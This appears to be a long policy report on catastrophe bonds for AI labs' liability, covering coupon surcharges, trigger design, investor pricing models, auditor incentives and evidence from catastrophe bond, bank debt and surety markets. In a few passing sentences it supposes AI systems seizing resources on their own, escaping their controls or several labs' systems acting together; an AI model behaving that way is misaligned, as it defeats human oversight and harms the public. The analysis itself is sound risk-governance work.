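A small saving can still justify a cheap precaution. If spending $1 million on better containment would get a lab from 14% to 10% and save it $4 million, the lab would have a good reason to do it. But it wouldn't give up a three-month lead worth $1 billion for the same saving.

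The score might matter more than the surcharge if customers or regulators paid attention to it. Investors would also have far more power if governments made a bond a condition of operating, as Reti and Weil suggest they could. A lab that couldn't sell its bond would then have to stop, however rich it was. Reti and Weil add that a failure to sell at plausible prices would suggest that the danger is greater than labs or regulators had assumed. It would be weak evidence, though, since investors might also stay away if they found the contract unclear or already owned too many AI shares.

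### Who would do the checking?

The surcharge changes what investors have to gain from a safer lab. Consider again the investor who owns the whole of a $500 million bond and could lower the yearly chance of losing it from 2% to 1.5%. With a fixed coupon, this investor's expected losses fall by $2.5 million a year and the income stays the same. With a surcharge, the income falls as well. If S is the size of the bond, Δp the reduction in risk, and k the number of points by which the coupon falls for each point of risk, the investor's average gain is

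S × Δp × (1 − k)

This is zero when k is 1 and negative when k is larger. Reti and Weil's low estimate, a 10% coupon for a 2% risk, has a k of 5 if the coupon stays in proportion to the risk. Lowering the risk to 1.5% would then cut the coupon to 7.5%, and the investor would give up $12.5 million of income to avoid $2.5 million of expected losses.

Investors demand such high coupons because they dislike the risk, so this doesn't mean they would want a disaster. If the surcharge is set correctly, the lower risk makes up for the lower income. But an investor who is equally happy with either combination of risk and income won't pay $1 million for a monitor.

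Investors would have a reason to watch the lab if the index were wrong or slow. Suppose a lab lets its safeguards lapse in March and the assessors don't notice until December. For nine months investors carry extra risk without being paid for it. They would want the assessors to be quick and accurate, and a fund that spotted the lapse early might try to sell its bonds to one that hadn't. *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024) points out that such securities are rarely traded after the first sale, so even that could be difficult.

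So the surcharge gives the lab a reason to be safer but leaves most of the checking to the assessors, who lose nothing if the lab causes a disaster. Reti and Weil don't say who would pay them. Trout and colleagues, discussing the proposal, doubt that bond prices would reveal much about the danger, because labs know far more than investors and somebody still has to do the expensive work of assessing the risk. Bonds, they write, "cannot substitute for the machinery of standard setting, underwriting, and auditing." Weil is one of that paper's many authors, though he may not endorse all of it.

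### When should the bond pay?

A trigger based on court awards would match what the lab owes, but it would be slow. If the $300 million break-in happened in the second year of a three-year bond, the lawsuit might last until the sixth. The vehicle would have to keep the investors' money long after the bond was due to mature, or return it before anyone knew whether the lab was liable. Some specialist investors are wary of such delays. Artemis' *Leadenhall cautious on ILS expansion into longer tailed & casualty risks* reports that Luca Albertini, head of the fund manager Leadenhall Capital Partners, has reservations about liability risks that take years to settle.

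A parametric trigger would be faster. Reti and Weil's example is an AI system that gains access, on its own, to more than a set amount of resources. Seismologists can measure an earthquake, but much of the evidence for this event would be in the lab's own records. The lab could also collect money when it owed nothing. If a model took over thousands of computers but did little damage, the lab might receive $300 million for its own failure. Unlike an earthquake trigger, this one would not be information-insensitive, because the lab's precautions affect the chance of a payout. Investors would therefore still have a reason to examine the lab.

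The third possibility is for the bond to pay out when AI-related losses across the industry pass a certain total. Nobody would have to decide which lab was to blame, but each lab would have less reason to be careful, as Reti and Weil acknowledge. They suggest the index-linked surcharge could partly make up for this, though at $4 million a year its effect would be small.

They expect early bonds to combine these triggers. For example, a technical failure could move the money into escrow, and the vehicle could release it once a court confirmed the lab was liable. This would stop a lab from profiting from a harmless failure, but it would bring back the delay.

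Readers of the commentary raised harder cases in the comments at AI Frontiers. One asked whether an AI system controls money that is legally in the name of a person who does whatever the system wants. The reader also asked what happens if AI systems from several labs act together, or if someone uses AI to get a biological weapon and then sets it off. A contract could settle each of these cases, but only if its drafters thought of them beforehand.

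Cyber catastrophe bonds, which cover losses from events such as large-scale hacking, show how hard this can be even in an established line of insurance. By 2023, insurers were collecting about $15 billion a year in cyber premiums. From the start of that year, at least five insurers and reinsurers issued securities tied to cyber risk, including about $800 million of catastrophe bonds. Pain found that the deals still differed over which events counted, how long an event could last, which damage they covered, and how they worded exclusions for war and failures of critical infrastructure. The market has not grown rapidly since. Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026) reported in September that no new cyber bonds of the standard type had been issued that year. Brittany Baker of the modelling firm CyberCube attributed this to wider conditions in the insurance market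 and said that investors were still interested.

Another reader objected that after the worst AI catastrophes "there will be no courts, no measurement, no industry." A bond could help with such a catastrophe only by making it less likely. Reti and Weil claim that bonds would reduce the risk even of events that could cause human extinction, because labs would take more precautions to lower their coupons. The whole benefit in these cases therefore depends on the surcharge.

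### What return would investors demand?

Papyshev and colleagues imagine an investor with one unit of money, who can put it in a safe asset or an AI bond. The safe asset returns r. The bond returns R unless the AI system does enough harm to trigger it, in which case the investor loses everything. Z is the system's impact, negative if harmful, and the bond is triggered if Z is at or below a threshold τ. F(τ) is the probability the investor assigns to that happening.

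The investor's satisfaction from having wealth w is 1 − e^(−aw), where a larger a means a stronger dislike of risk. Having nothing gives a satisfaction of zero. Investors will move their money into whichever asset they prefer until the two are equally attractive, which happens when

1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − F(τ)) × (1 − e^(−aR))

The left side is the satisfaction from the safe asset. The right side is the satisfaction from the bond if it doesn't pay out, multiplied by the chance that it won't. Solving for R gives

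R = −(1/a) × ln[(e^(−ar) − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ))]

Suppose a is 1, the safe asset earns 4% (so r is 1.04) and the investor thinks there is a 2% chance of losing everything. Then R is −ln(0.3335 / 0.98), or about 1.078, so the investor wants a return of about 7.8%, which is 3.8 points more than the safe asset earns. An investor who didn't mind risk would want only 2.1 points more than the safe asset earns, enough to cover the average loss.

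The formula has a solution only if F(τ) is less than e^(−ar), which is about 35% with these numbers. Above that level, no return is high enough to persuade the investor to buy the bond. A very cautious investor, with an a of 4, would refuse the bond at any price even if the chance of loss were only 2%.

The result depends heavily on a, which is hard to know. Raising a from 1 to 2.5 increases the spread from 3.8 points to almost 12, the middle of Reti and Weil's range. The model can fit almost any plausible price, so it gives no independent reason to expect any particular one.

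Papyshev and colleagues use it to prove that investors accept a lower return if they expect the system to have a better impact on average. They also prove that investors accept a lower return if they are more certain about the impact, provided they expect it to be better than the trigger level. Investors prefer a predictable system because they get nothing extra if it does unexpectedly well but lose everything if it does very badly.

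The model gives Z a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a mean μ and a spread s, so that

F(τ) = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

If μ is 0, s is 1 and τ is −4, investors assign a 1.8% chance to a payout, and R is 1.074. Suppose the lab publishes information that makes investors more certain, reducing s to 0.8, but doesn't change the AI system. The chance they assign to a payout falls to 0.7%, and R falls to 1.052. The lab now has to pay only 1.2 percentage points more than the safe asset, down from 3.4.

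The paper presents this as a reward for openness. Its calculation holds the expected impact fixed, so the reward applies if the information is reassuring or neutral. But a lab whose incident records would alarm investors could pay more after publishing them, which gives it a reason to keep them private.

More basically, the model takes investors' beliefs as given. Nobody pays to find out whether a lab is safe, and the lab doesn't decide how much to spend on precautions. A persuasive but misleading report therefore lowers R by as much as a real improvement. Papyshev and colleagues conclude that markets designed to "price the unknown" can govern AI risks on their own, but they prove only that investors charge less for a bond they believe is safer. Whether that belief is justified depends on the auditors, who don't appear in the equations.

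### Letting labs write their own triggers

Papyshev and colleagues would let each lab decide which harm its bond covers and how bad that harm must be to count. They argue that no regulator can list in advance everything an AI system might do, and that any fixed list would soon be out of date. A lab would have to put its definition in writing before selling the bond, which would force it to think about what could go wrong. Investors would demand a higher return if the definition was bad.

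This should work for vague triggers, since investors want to know when they would lose their money. The paper says it would also work for triggers that are too narrow, but the model implies the opposite. If the lab in the last example moves its threshold from −4 to −6, so that only a much worse disaster counts, the chance of a payout falls from 1.8% to 0.25%, and R falls from 1.074 to 1.045. Investors like a bond that almost never pays out, and the lab gets cheap cover that looks responsible, but the people the lab harms get nothing unless the disaster is extreme.

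The paper answers that auditors would give a weak trigger a poor rating and investors would follow the ratings. But if investors can see that a bond is unlikely to lose them money, an auditor's view that it does too little for victims gives them no reason to charge more. Somebody with the victims' interests in mind, probably a regulator, would have to set a minimum standard for the trigger.

The design is better for victims in another respect, though, because the investors' money goes directly to them, whereas an ordinary catastrophe bond pays its sponsor.

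### Assessors paid by the lab

Investors in these bonds wouldn't need to understand AI, because accredited auditors would rate each lab's risk management and its trigger. Investors would then compare the ratings with the returns on offer. Papyshev and colleagues expect auditors only to certify that the lab has good methods for understanding and managing its risks, not to predict what an AI system will do.

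The lab would pay these auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as in credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Papyshev and colleagues propose several protections. A neutral body would assign auditors in rotation from an approved list, so that labs couldn't choose lenient ones. Auditors could not sell other services to a lab they audited or accept a fee that depended on the audit's result. An oversight board would have other experts review a random sample of reports, and would penalise bias or incompetence.

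Good experimental evidence supports rules like these. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. State rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports. Even so, 29% of audits under the existing system falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Audits often cost less than proper measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements.

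The researchers changed the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. An independent team repeated some of the measurements without warning, with a 20% chance of a repeat visit. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

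These results support most of what Papyshev and colleagues propose, and they suggest two improvements. Gujarat's three-year limit had not kept auditors honest while factories could still choose them, so assigning auditors neutrally probably matters more than rotating them. A central fund also paid the auditors, which makes their pay less dependent on the client than a ban on success fees would. But the researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

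A pollution reading is also much easier to check than a safety rating. The second team in Gujarat could return to the same factory and measure the same pollutant, usually within a couple of weeks, but nobody can measure a lab's yearly chance of disaster. A second auditor could repeat a test of a model's hacking ability, or ask whether staff really followed a procedure. Random checks of this kind would discourage outright lying, but they would reveal much less about whether the overall rating was too generous. Gujarat's regulator could also shut a polluting factory down, while a lab with a poor rating would pay a few million dollars more.

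### No loss record, falling shares and locked-up money

Even good auditors would have no history of AI catastrophes to work from. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) raise this problem in discussing insurance and catastrophe bonds for AI, and propose copying an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that explodes over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

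A similar exercise for AI would help investors judge how large a loss might be, and therefore how much cover a lab needs. It would help them less in judging how likely the loss is, because the Treasury asks insurers to assume that the attack has happened. Investors also need that probability to price a bond, and Reti and Weil's 2% is a guess at it.

Investors also like ordinary catastrophe bonds because hurricanes and earthquakes have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster, however, would probably make AI shares fall just as the bondholders lost their money. Pain says investors already worry about this with cyber bonds, and AXA IM Alts' *A more diverse ILS landscape* warns that adding such risks to a portfolio may bring "false diversification". The model in *AI Risk Bonds* leaves the problem out, since its investor owns either the bond or the safe asset and nothing else.

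The hedge that Reti and Weil suggest, a bet against technology shares, could be expensive. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of AI bonds that pay 12%, and bets against $50 million of AI shares. If there is no disaster and the shares rise by 24%, the fund loses $12 million on the bet, which is everything it earned from the bonds.

The last difficulty is that a bond ties up a lot of money. An insurer might promise $100 million of cover to each of five labs, each with a 2% yearly chance of needing it. If the risks are independent, the chance that three or more labs claim in the same year is about 1 in 13,000, so the insurer could back $500 million of promises quite safely with $200 million of capital. Catastrophe bonds offering the same cover would need the full $500 million. Trout and colleagues say this is why such bonds are expensive, and they put the bonds' share of the cyber insurance market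 at only about 0.5%.

Papyshev and colleagues reply that the money is certain to be there, even after a disaster that would bankrupt an insurer. They also argue that pooling doesn't work well for rare and extreme AI risks. This is a good answer if the labs' risks are closely linked, because the insurer would also need $500 million if one flaw could cause a disaster at all five labs at once.

It is a weaker answer to their own question of what a bond offers that self-insurance does not. A lab could put $100 million of its own money in escrow for victims, who would be as sure of payment as with a bond. The lab would save $10 million to $14 million a year in coupons, though it would lose whatever else it could have earned with the money. It would also bear the whole loss, so there would be no moral hazard. The bond's main advantage over escrow is that it gives outsiders a stake in the lab's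 safety, which helps only if they examine the lab or pay someone else to do it.

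## Market evidence: what catastrophe bond investors check

Investors have bought catastrophe bonds since the 1990s, leaving a long record of what they examine and what they charge extra for. Most of that record concerns storms and earthquakes. An insurer that sponsors a bond can't cause these disasters, but it can increase the losses by covering flimsy houses or paying doubtful claims. A few bonds more closely resemble the case of an AI lab because they cover fires started by a power company, misconduct inside a bank, or hacking.

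Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) counts 48 deals worth $11.3 billion between April and June 2026, a record for any quarter. Bonds with an indemnity trigger, which pay according to the sponsor's own losses, made up 81% of that sum, so most investors bear the consequences of how the sponsor runs its business. Bonds with a purely parametric trigger, which don't expose investors to those consequences, made up about 3%. In late November, Evans (2026) reported in *144A catastrophe bond issuance set to break annual issuance record in 2026* that sales of 144A bonds, the standard type, were heading for an annual record.

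All this money has made investors less choosy. In the middle of the year the average coupon was still about three times the expected loss, but by October the spread (what a bond pays above a safe interest rate) was low enough to attract more sponsors, according to Willard (2026), in *Lower spread environment may encourage more cat bond sponsors in Q4’26*. Terms have loosened too. Harry White of the data firm Verisk writes in the Artemis report that bonds covering several kinds of disaster, or adding up many losses over a year, have returned. Investors who have to compete for bonds have little power to make demands of a sponsor.

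### Who studies the risk

Specialist modelling firms do most of the analysis. *Determinants of the cat bond spread at issuance* (Braun, 2012) describes their method. The firm simulates many possible disasters, each with a probability and physical details such as wind speed. For each disaster, it estimates the damage to every building in a database of insured buildings, based on the building's age, size and materials. It then applies the terms of the insurance policies and the bond's trigger to calculate what investors would lose.

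Suppose a model simulates 10,000 years of hurricanes, and investors lose everything in 100 of those years and half their money in another 200. The chance of losing anything is then 3% a year, the chance of losing everything is 1%, and the expected loss is 2%. Investors see these figures in the offering documents, which also define the trigger. If the bond covers the sponsor's own losses, the documents describe the property the sponsor insures and how the sponsor sells policies and settles claims.

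The sponsor normally hires the modelling firm, much as a lab would hire its own auditor. That is less worrying for hurricanes than it would be for AI, because large funds can license the same models and run them independently. More than a century of storm records also limits how wrong a hurricane model can be, while labs have no comparable record.

The buyers are mostly specialists too. Tomunen (2021) tested whose appetite for risk sets the price. If large, diversified investors set it, hurricane risk would earn almost no reward beyond the expected loss, because one storm hardly matters to their portfolios. Instead, a measure of how much disaster risk the specialist asset managers bear explained 71% of the variation in the bonds' expected returns. This helps monitoring, because a specialist with a lot at stake has more reason to study a bond than a pension fund with a small holding, although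 these funds' expertise is in weather.

Investors don't rely heavily on credit ratings either. *Catastrophe bond pricing in the primary market* (Chatoro, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) reports that most bonds from the preceding eight years had no rating, which left investors to do their own checks. It is hard to know how thorough those checks are. In May 2026 sponsors completed 20 deals, about one every working day, and nine sponsors entered the market for the first time that spring. John Seo of Fermat Capital Management, a hedge fund that specialises in these bonds, counted 16 newcomers in 2025, up to eight times the usual number (Bloomberg, *Hedge Fund Fermat Calls Surge in Cat-Bond Sales Breathtaking*, 2026). A fund can keep up with that pace if the analysis follows a standard pattern. A bond on an AI lab would not fit that pattern, so somebody would have to spend weeks analysing it.

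### Does the sponsor's identity affect the price?

If investors study sponsors, a well-run sponsor should pay less than a badly run one for the same cover. Braun tested this on 356 bonds issued between 1997 and 2011, using regressions that separate the effect of each feature on the spread. The sponsor affected the spread, as did expected loss, the region covered, the price of ordinary reinsurance at the time and the spread on risky corporate bonds. The bond's size, its length, the type of disaster and the type of trigger made no clear difference.

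The sponsor result is narrow. Chatoro and colleagues point out that the published version of the study, Braun (2016), *Pricing in the Primary Market for Cat Bonds*, records only whether the sponsor was Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers. Swiss Re's special price could mean that investors have looked closely at its business, or equally that they like dealing with a famous company that returns to the market every year.

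Chatoro and colleagues took on the question directly, with 704 bonds from 101 issuers (sponsors, in the terms used here) sold between 1997 and 2020. Their model is

P_ij = β₀ + u_j + β₁X₁_ij + … + β₇X₇_ij + ε_ij

where P_ij is the premium on bond i from sponsor j. The seven Xs are the expected loss, the kind of disaster, the length of the bond, whether it has an investment-grade rating, whether it combines several triggers, and two measures of market conditions. The term u_j is the amount by which sponsor j's bonds pay more or less than other bonds with the same features, and ε_ij is whatever remains unexplained.

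Expected loss had by far the largest effect on what the bonds paid. Its effect size was 3.01 on a standard measure where statisticians call 0.35 or more large. Bonds on American hurricanes and earthquakes, or on several perils at once, paid 2.25 percentage points more than those on less common risks. Bonds with an investment-grade rating paid 2.67 points less, and those that combined triggers paid 0.71 points more.

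The sponsors' own effect, u_j, had a standard deviation of 0.59 points. If the effects follow a normal curve, as the model assumes, about two-thirds of sponsors pay within 0.6 points of what their bonds' features would predict. On a $300 million bond, 0.6 points is $1.8 million a year. The paper's abstract attributes 26% of price variation to the sponsor, but that seems to come from dividing one standard deviation by the sum of two (0.59 and 1.7). The usual calculation squares them first:

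0.59² / (0.59² + 1.7²) ≈ 0.11

This gives 11%, a figure that the paper also reports.

Investors care who the sponsor is, though not very much, and it is less clear why. Prices differed more among sponsors that had raised less money in the market, which fits the idea that investors are nervous about names they don't know. If prices reflect familiarity, a lab would get better terms by selling many bonds, whether or not it was careful.

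Götze and Gürtler (2018), in *Sponsor- and trigger-specific determinants of CAT bond premia*, come closer to measuring quality. Using the prices that dealers quoted for bonds after the first sale, they found that premiums varied with the sponsor's credit rating, how diversified its business was, and whether it had helped to arrange and sell its own bond. The sponsor's bankruptcy shouldn't hurt investors much, because their money sits in a separate vehicle, so they may instead treat a good rating as a sign that the company is well run in general. However, rating distinctions finer than investment grade or below made no systematic difference, which suggests that investors' judgement is rather coarse.

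All these studies include only the bonds that investors bought, so they omit any sponsor so careless that nobody would take its risk. Investors could be doing a good deal of screening by refusing to buy, and bond prices wouldn't reflect it.

The effect may also be small for a reason that doesn't apply to AI labs. A careless insurer might pay out 10% more than a careful one after the same hurricane, but the hurricane is equally likely for both, whereas a lab's carelessness raises the chance of the disaster itself. Investors might therefore be rational to give little attention to an insurer's management, and might still examine a lab's far more closely.

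### Do they charge for carelessness?

If investors worried about the moral hazard of an indemnity trigger, they would demand a higher return on indemnity bonds than on parametric ones.

The evidence is mixed. Braun found no such charge when bonds were first sold, and Gürtler, Hibbeln and Winkelvos (2016), in *The Impact of the Financial Crisis and Natural Catastrophes on CAT Bonds*, found none in later trading. Götze and Gürtler, also using later prices, did find one. When Chatoro and colleagues replaced combined triggers with indemnity triggers in their model, it fitted the data slightly less well.

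One possible explanation is that the contracts already deal with the problem. Gürtler and his co-authors note that most indemnity bonds make the sponsor share losses above the trigger with investors. Suppose a bond covers 90% of an insurer's losses between $500 million and $800 million. The insurer still pays ten cents of each dollar lost in that range, so it has some reason to keep checking claims. If that were enough to keep sponsors careful, investors would have no reason to charge for the risk of carelessness.

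Investors' checks don't seem to be enough to keep insurers careful. In *Risk transfer and moral hazard*, Götze and Gürtler (2020) looked for carelessness in the annual statements of American insurers. They measured care by what an insurer spends on handling claims, including legal defence and other work that keeps payouts down. They compared insurers that had sponsored indemnity bonds with similar ones that had not, and followed the same companies over time. The sponsors showed signs of taking less care before a disaster, though not after one. Sponsors that kept a share of the losses did better on this measure.

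Their earlier account of this work, *Risk Transfer and Moral Hazard* (Götze and Gürtler, 2018), adds that the effect was stronger for bonds with a higher expected loss and depended on the size of the company. When a disaster triggered a bond, sponsors tended to spend more on handling claims. This spending is an indirect measure of care, since an insurer might spend less because it has become more efficient. Still, the pattern is what the theory predicts, and it appears in a market full of specialists who know the theory well.

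Götze and Gürtler think the dependence on company size helps explain why other studies disagree about prices. Investors would have to work out from outside how much each sponsor is likely to relax, which is difficult. This would be harder with a lab, because nobody publishes how often its engineers skip a safety test, while an insurer's annual statement at least shows its spending on claims in each state.

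The finding about shared losses is the most useful one here for designing an AI bond. A lab that sold a $300 million bond could agree to pay a tenth of any covered harm itself, which would cost it up to $33 million on top of the investors' $300 million. This arrangement would not require investors to see anything inside the lab.

### When the collateral failed

Some of the worst failures in this market came from how investors' money was held, not from disasters. A catastrophe bond is supposed to expose investors only to the risk of the catastrophe, because their money sits in secure assets. Until late 2008, many of the vehicles that issued these bonds bought riskier assets and relied on a total return swap, a contract with a bank, to offset the added risk. The vehicle paid the bank whatever the assets earned, and in return the bank paid interest at a rate that moved with the market and promised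 to cover any fall in the assets' value.

Lehman Brothers was the bank in four of these deals: Ajax Re, Carillon, Newton Re and Willow Re. When it went bankrupt in September 2008, its promise became worthless just as the financial crisis was pushing down the value of the assets. All four bonds defaulted, although no storm or earthquake had triggered them. Braun blames the combination of the swap and the collateral, some of which was of low quality or would not mature in time to repay investors.

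Investors could have spotted the problem. The swap and the collateral rules were part of the deal they bought, and judging a bank's credit is ordinary work in finance. But they wanted hurricane risk, and they seem to have paid little attention to the rest. They reacted only after the failure. New deals either dropped the swap or had strict limits on what the vehicle could buy, closer monitoring of the collateral and a duty to top it up if it lost value. Sales of new bonds fell sharply in 2008, so sponsors that wanted money had good reason to accept these terms. This is probably the clearest case of catastrophe bond investors changing how a deal works.

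In the Vesttoo fraud of 2023, the insurers' side of the deal failed to check the investors' guarantees. Vesttoo was an Israeli start-up that matched insurers with investors who would supposedly protect them, mostly through private reinsurance contracts rather than standard catastrophe bonds. The investors' side offered letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if asked, instead of cash. In July 2023 it emerged that letters in the name of China Construction Bank were forgeries. Vesttoo filed for bankruptcy the next month, and insurers that thought they had billions of dollars of protection had to replace it.

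Experienced insurers and brokers had accepted those letters. A direct call to the bank, through a number that Vesttoo had not supplied, might have exposed the fraud, but each company in the chain could assume that another had made the call. This is a free-rider problem. For an AI bond, it matters mainly to regulators and potential victims, who would be relying on the money without having handled it. A rule requiring cash or Treasury bills, held by an independent trustee, would protect them better than trust in sophisticated counterparties.

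### Fires, rogue traders and hackers

Few catastrophe bonds cover risks that the sponsor largely controls, and the best example of such a risk is wildfire liability. The higher return that PG&E's investors demanded shows that they were wary of the risk, but it did not make the power lines safer.

A second Californian utility, San Diego Gas & Electric, sold a wildfire liability bond in 2018, for $125 million. Chatoro and colleagues included it in their data, so its price can be compared with the prices of other sponsors' bonds that cover very unlikely losses. The last column is the premium minus the expected loss, which is what investors earn on average for taking the risk.

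| Sponsor | Expected loss | Premium | Premium minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego Gas & Electric | 0.21% | 4.06% | 3.85 points |
| California's state workers' compensation fund | 0.25% | 2.75% | 2.51 points |
| Électricité de France | 0.28% | 2.74% | 2.46 points |
| State Farm | 0.28% | 2.37% | 2.09 points |

The utility paid 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points more than the others. Investors may have charged some of that for the risk that it would neglect its equipment. But the bonds date from different years, and investors trusted wildfire models less than hurricane models, so comparing four sponsors can't show how much. The extra charge came to at most about $2.2 million a year, a small sum for a company that runs an electricity grid.

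In 2016, Credit Suisse sponsored a five-year bond of 220 million Swiss francs, through a vehicle called Operational Re, to cover its own operational losses. These include losses from rogue trading, fraud, computer failures and accounting mistakes. The bond appealed to the bank largely because regulators require banks to hold capital against such losses, and insurance can reduce the amount.

This bond resembles a bond on a lab's conduct more than any other sold so far. Buyers could study the bank's accounts and its record of past losses, but a fund with a few million francs at stake was very unlikely to inspect the trading floor. The contract protected buyers by making the bank bear about 3.5 billion francs of operational losses in a year, roughly sixteen times the bond's value, before the bond paid anything. A bank that would first lose that much of its own money has a strong reason to be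 careful, even if investors don't monitor it.

The bank's later history shows how little such a bond can do. In 2021 Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, an investment firm it had lent to, collapsed. Lawyers the bank hired to investigate blamed a fundamental failure of management and controls. Yet the bank booked most of the loss as a bad loan, which is credit risk, so a bond on operational risk might not have to cover it. Two years later UBS took over Credit Suisse in an emergency rescue.

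A lab's bond could have the same problem with categories. If a customer modified a model and it then caused damage, the lab might blame a failure of its safeguards, while the investors might blame misuse by the customer. An investor who hopes to win that argument has less reason to worry about the safeguards.

With cyber catastrophe bonds, investors are further from whoever controls the risk. The insurer Beazley sponsored the first in January 2023, a $45 million private deal that would pay Beazley if claims from a single event exceeded $300 million. The investors could examine how Beazley chose its customers and what a modelling firm thought a large attack would cost. They could not see the computer security of the thousands of companies that Beazley insured and had no contract with any of them, so they had to trust that Beazley was checking it.

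The investors were even further removed from the software companies whose mistakes can cause such an event. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Insured losses were not large enough for the cyber bonds to pay out. If they had been, the investors would have lost money because of the carelessness of a company that had never asked them for money.

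AI labs are in a similar position. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a fault at one of them could produce claims from many insured firms at once. Investors in a cyber bond could already be carrying part of that risk unless the contract excludes it. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at the model supplier for now, because such losses are too hard to insure. That would protect investors, but it would remove one of the few financial reasons anyone outside the labs might have to ask about these failures.

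No bond yet appears to cover an AI lab's own conduct. Every deal on Artemis' list for the second quarter of 2026 covers natural disasters or unspecified property risks. First-quarter deals also included bonds covering healthcare and terrorism and one private deal covering cloud outages, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bond momentum persists in Q1 2026* (2026). The bonds that AI Frontiers described in January remain a proposal.

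Insurers nevertheless plan to use catastrophe bonds to cover the AI industry's data centres. ProgramBusiness' *Insurers Turn to Catastrophe Bonds to Expand Data Center Risk Coverage* (2026) describes proposed bonds that would provide up to $1 billion of cover for damage to one data centre or a group of them, mainly from earthquakes and hurricanes. Lenders also want protection against the loss of expensive chips, delays in construction, and interruptions to power and water. Insurers are working on separate arrangements for cyberattacks and lost business. Laurent Rousseau of the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter thought that such a bond might pay at least two percentage points more than government debt.

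Investors in a data-centre bond would want to know about flood defences and fault lines, but they would have no reason to ask what the computers were running. If a lab's model escaped its controls and damaged much of the internet but not the building, investors would still be repaid in full. But these deals may introduce the labs and their financiers to the funds that buy catastrophe bonds.

### Bank bondholders: noticing risk and changing it

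Economists have studied investors as monitors most closely in banking. Subordinated debt is a bond whose holders are repaid after depositors and most other lenders if a bank fails. They earn a fixed rate of interest and gain nothing extra if the bank's gambles succeed, so they want it to be careful. From the 1980s, some economists and regulators proposed making large banks sell such debt regularly, hoping that its buyers would do some of the supervisors' work.

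Bond prices track risk when investors expect to bear the losses. Flannery and Sorescu (1996), in *Evidence of Bank Market Discipline in Subordinated Debenture Yields*, studied American banks from 1983 to 1991. In the early years, riskier banks paid hardly any more to borrow than safer ones. Investors had seen the government rescue Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, in 1984 and expected to be rescued too. As the authorities became more willing to let bondholders lose money, the gap between what risky and safe banks paid widened. Investors could presumably have told the banks apart all along, but started doing so only when they stood to lose money.

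A government might similarly rescue an AI lab it considered vital to national security. In that case, a catastrophe bond has an advantage over ordinary debt, because its investors lose money when the specified harm occurs, even if the lab survives. But if the government compensated the victims itself and released the lab from liability, a bond that depends on that liability might never pay out.

Higher borrowing costs are only useful if they change what the bank does. *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (Bliss and Flannery, 2002) separates two steps. First, investors may notice that a bank has become riskier, and its bonds then fall in price. The second step, influence, requires managers to respond by making the bank safer. Plenty of research supported the first step, but almost none had tested the second.

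Bliss and Flannery studied how large American banks acted after their share and bond prices moved. If investors had influence, managers should have responded to bad news by reassuring them, for example by borrowing less. Bliss and Flannery found some patterns of that kind, but no strong evidence that investors regularly influenced managers. The evidence was weakest for bondholders, who most resemble buyers of a catastrophe bond.

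Their test could miss some influence, because a manager who expects investors to punish a reckless loan may never make it, and then there is no fall in price to study. Ashcraft (2008), in *Does the Market Discipline Banks?*, found that troubled banks were more likely to recover if subordinated debt made up a larger share of their regulatory capital. So bondholders may have some effect when a bank is in distress, even if managers ignore them in ordinary times.

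A lab would have less to fear from its bondholders than a bank does. Banks have to keep borrowing from investors, so a bad reputation soon raises their borrowing costs. A catastrophe bond has a fixed coupon, and as Herrmann et al. (2021) explain, later news affects only the price at which investors trade it among themselves. The sponsor pays more after a bad year only when it next sells a bond. An insurer in Florida needs new cover every few years and can't easily go without it, but a lab that disliked the price could stop buying cover unless the law required it.

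Bank investors also have far more information. American banks publish detailed quarterly accounts in a form that regulators prescribe, and government examiners inspect the banks. Much of the information bondholders appear to notice is available because someone else forced the bank to produce it. Even though bondholders have this help and far more money at stake than any proposed AI bond would involve, there is little evidence that they change how banks behave.

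## Surety bonds and bonding requirements: natural experiments and defaults

American law mostly requires oil drillers, coal miners and builders on public contracts to hold a surety bond or equivalent security, while AI labs are free to operate without cover. These bonding requirements have produced better evidence than the bond market has, because economists can compare the same industry before and after a rule changed.

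### How a surety decides

NASBP's *Answers to 32 Questions Public and Private Owners Ask About Contract Bonding* (2024), a guide from the trade association of agents who sell these bonds, lists what a surety usually requires from a building contractor: three years of accounts, bank loan agreements, a report on work in progress, the résumés of key staff, letters of recommendation and the contract itself. If a few people own the firm, they also disclose their personal finances. The insurance publisher IRMI, in *Surety Bonds Explained*, calls the review "a form of credit analysis" and says underwriters look at character, capacity and capital.

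The bond caps what the surety can pay at an amount called the penal sum. For a bond guaranteeing that a building will be completed, this is normally the full contract price. If the contractor abandons the job, the surety investigates and can then finish the work, find someone else to finish it, or pay.

The contractor also signs an indemnity agreement, which gives the surety rights well beyond repayment. *Suretyship* (2026), a guide to these agreements by the law firm Clark Hill, says they usually let the surety demand collateral as soon as it thinks it may have to pay. Many let it settle claims in the contractor's name. The agreements also let the surety read the contractor's books, and most courts will order a reluctant contractor to open them.

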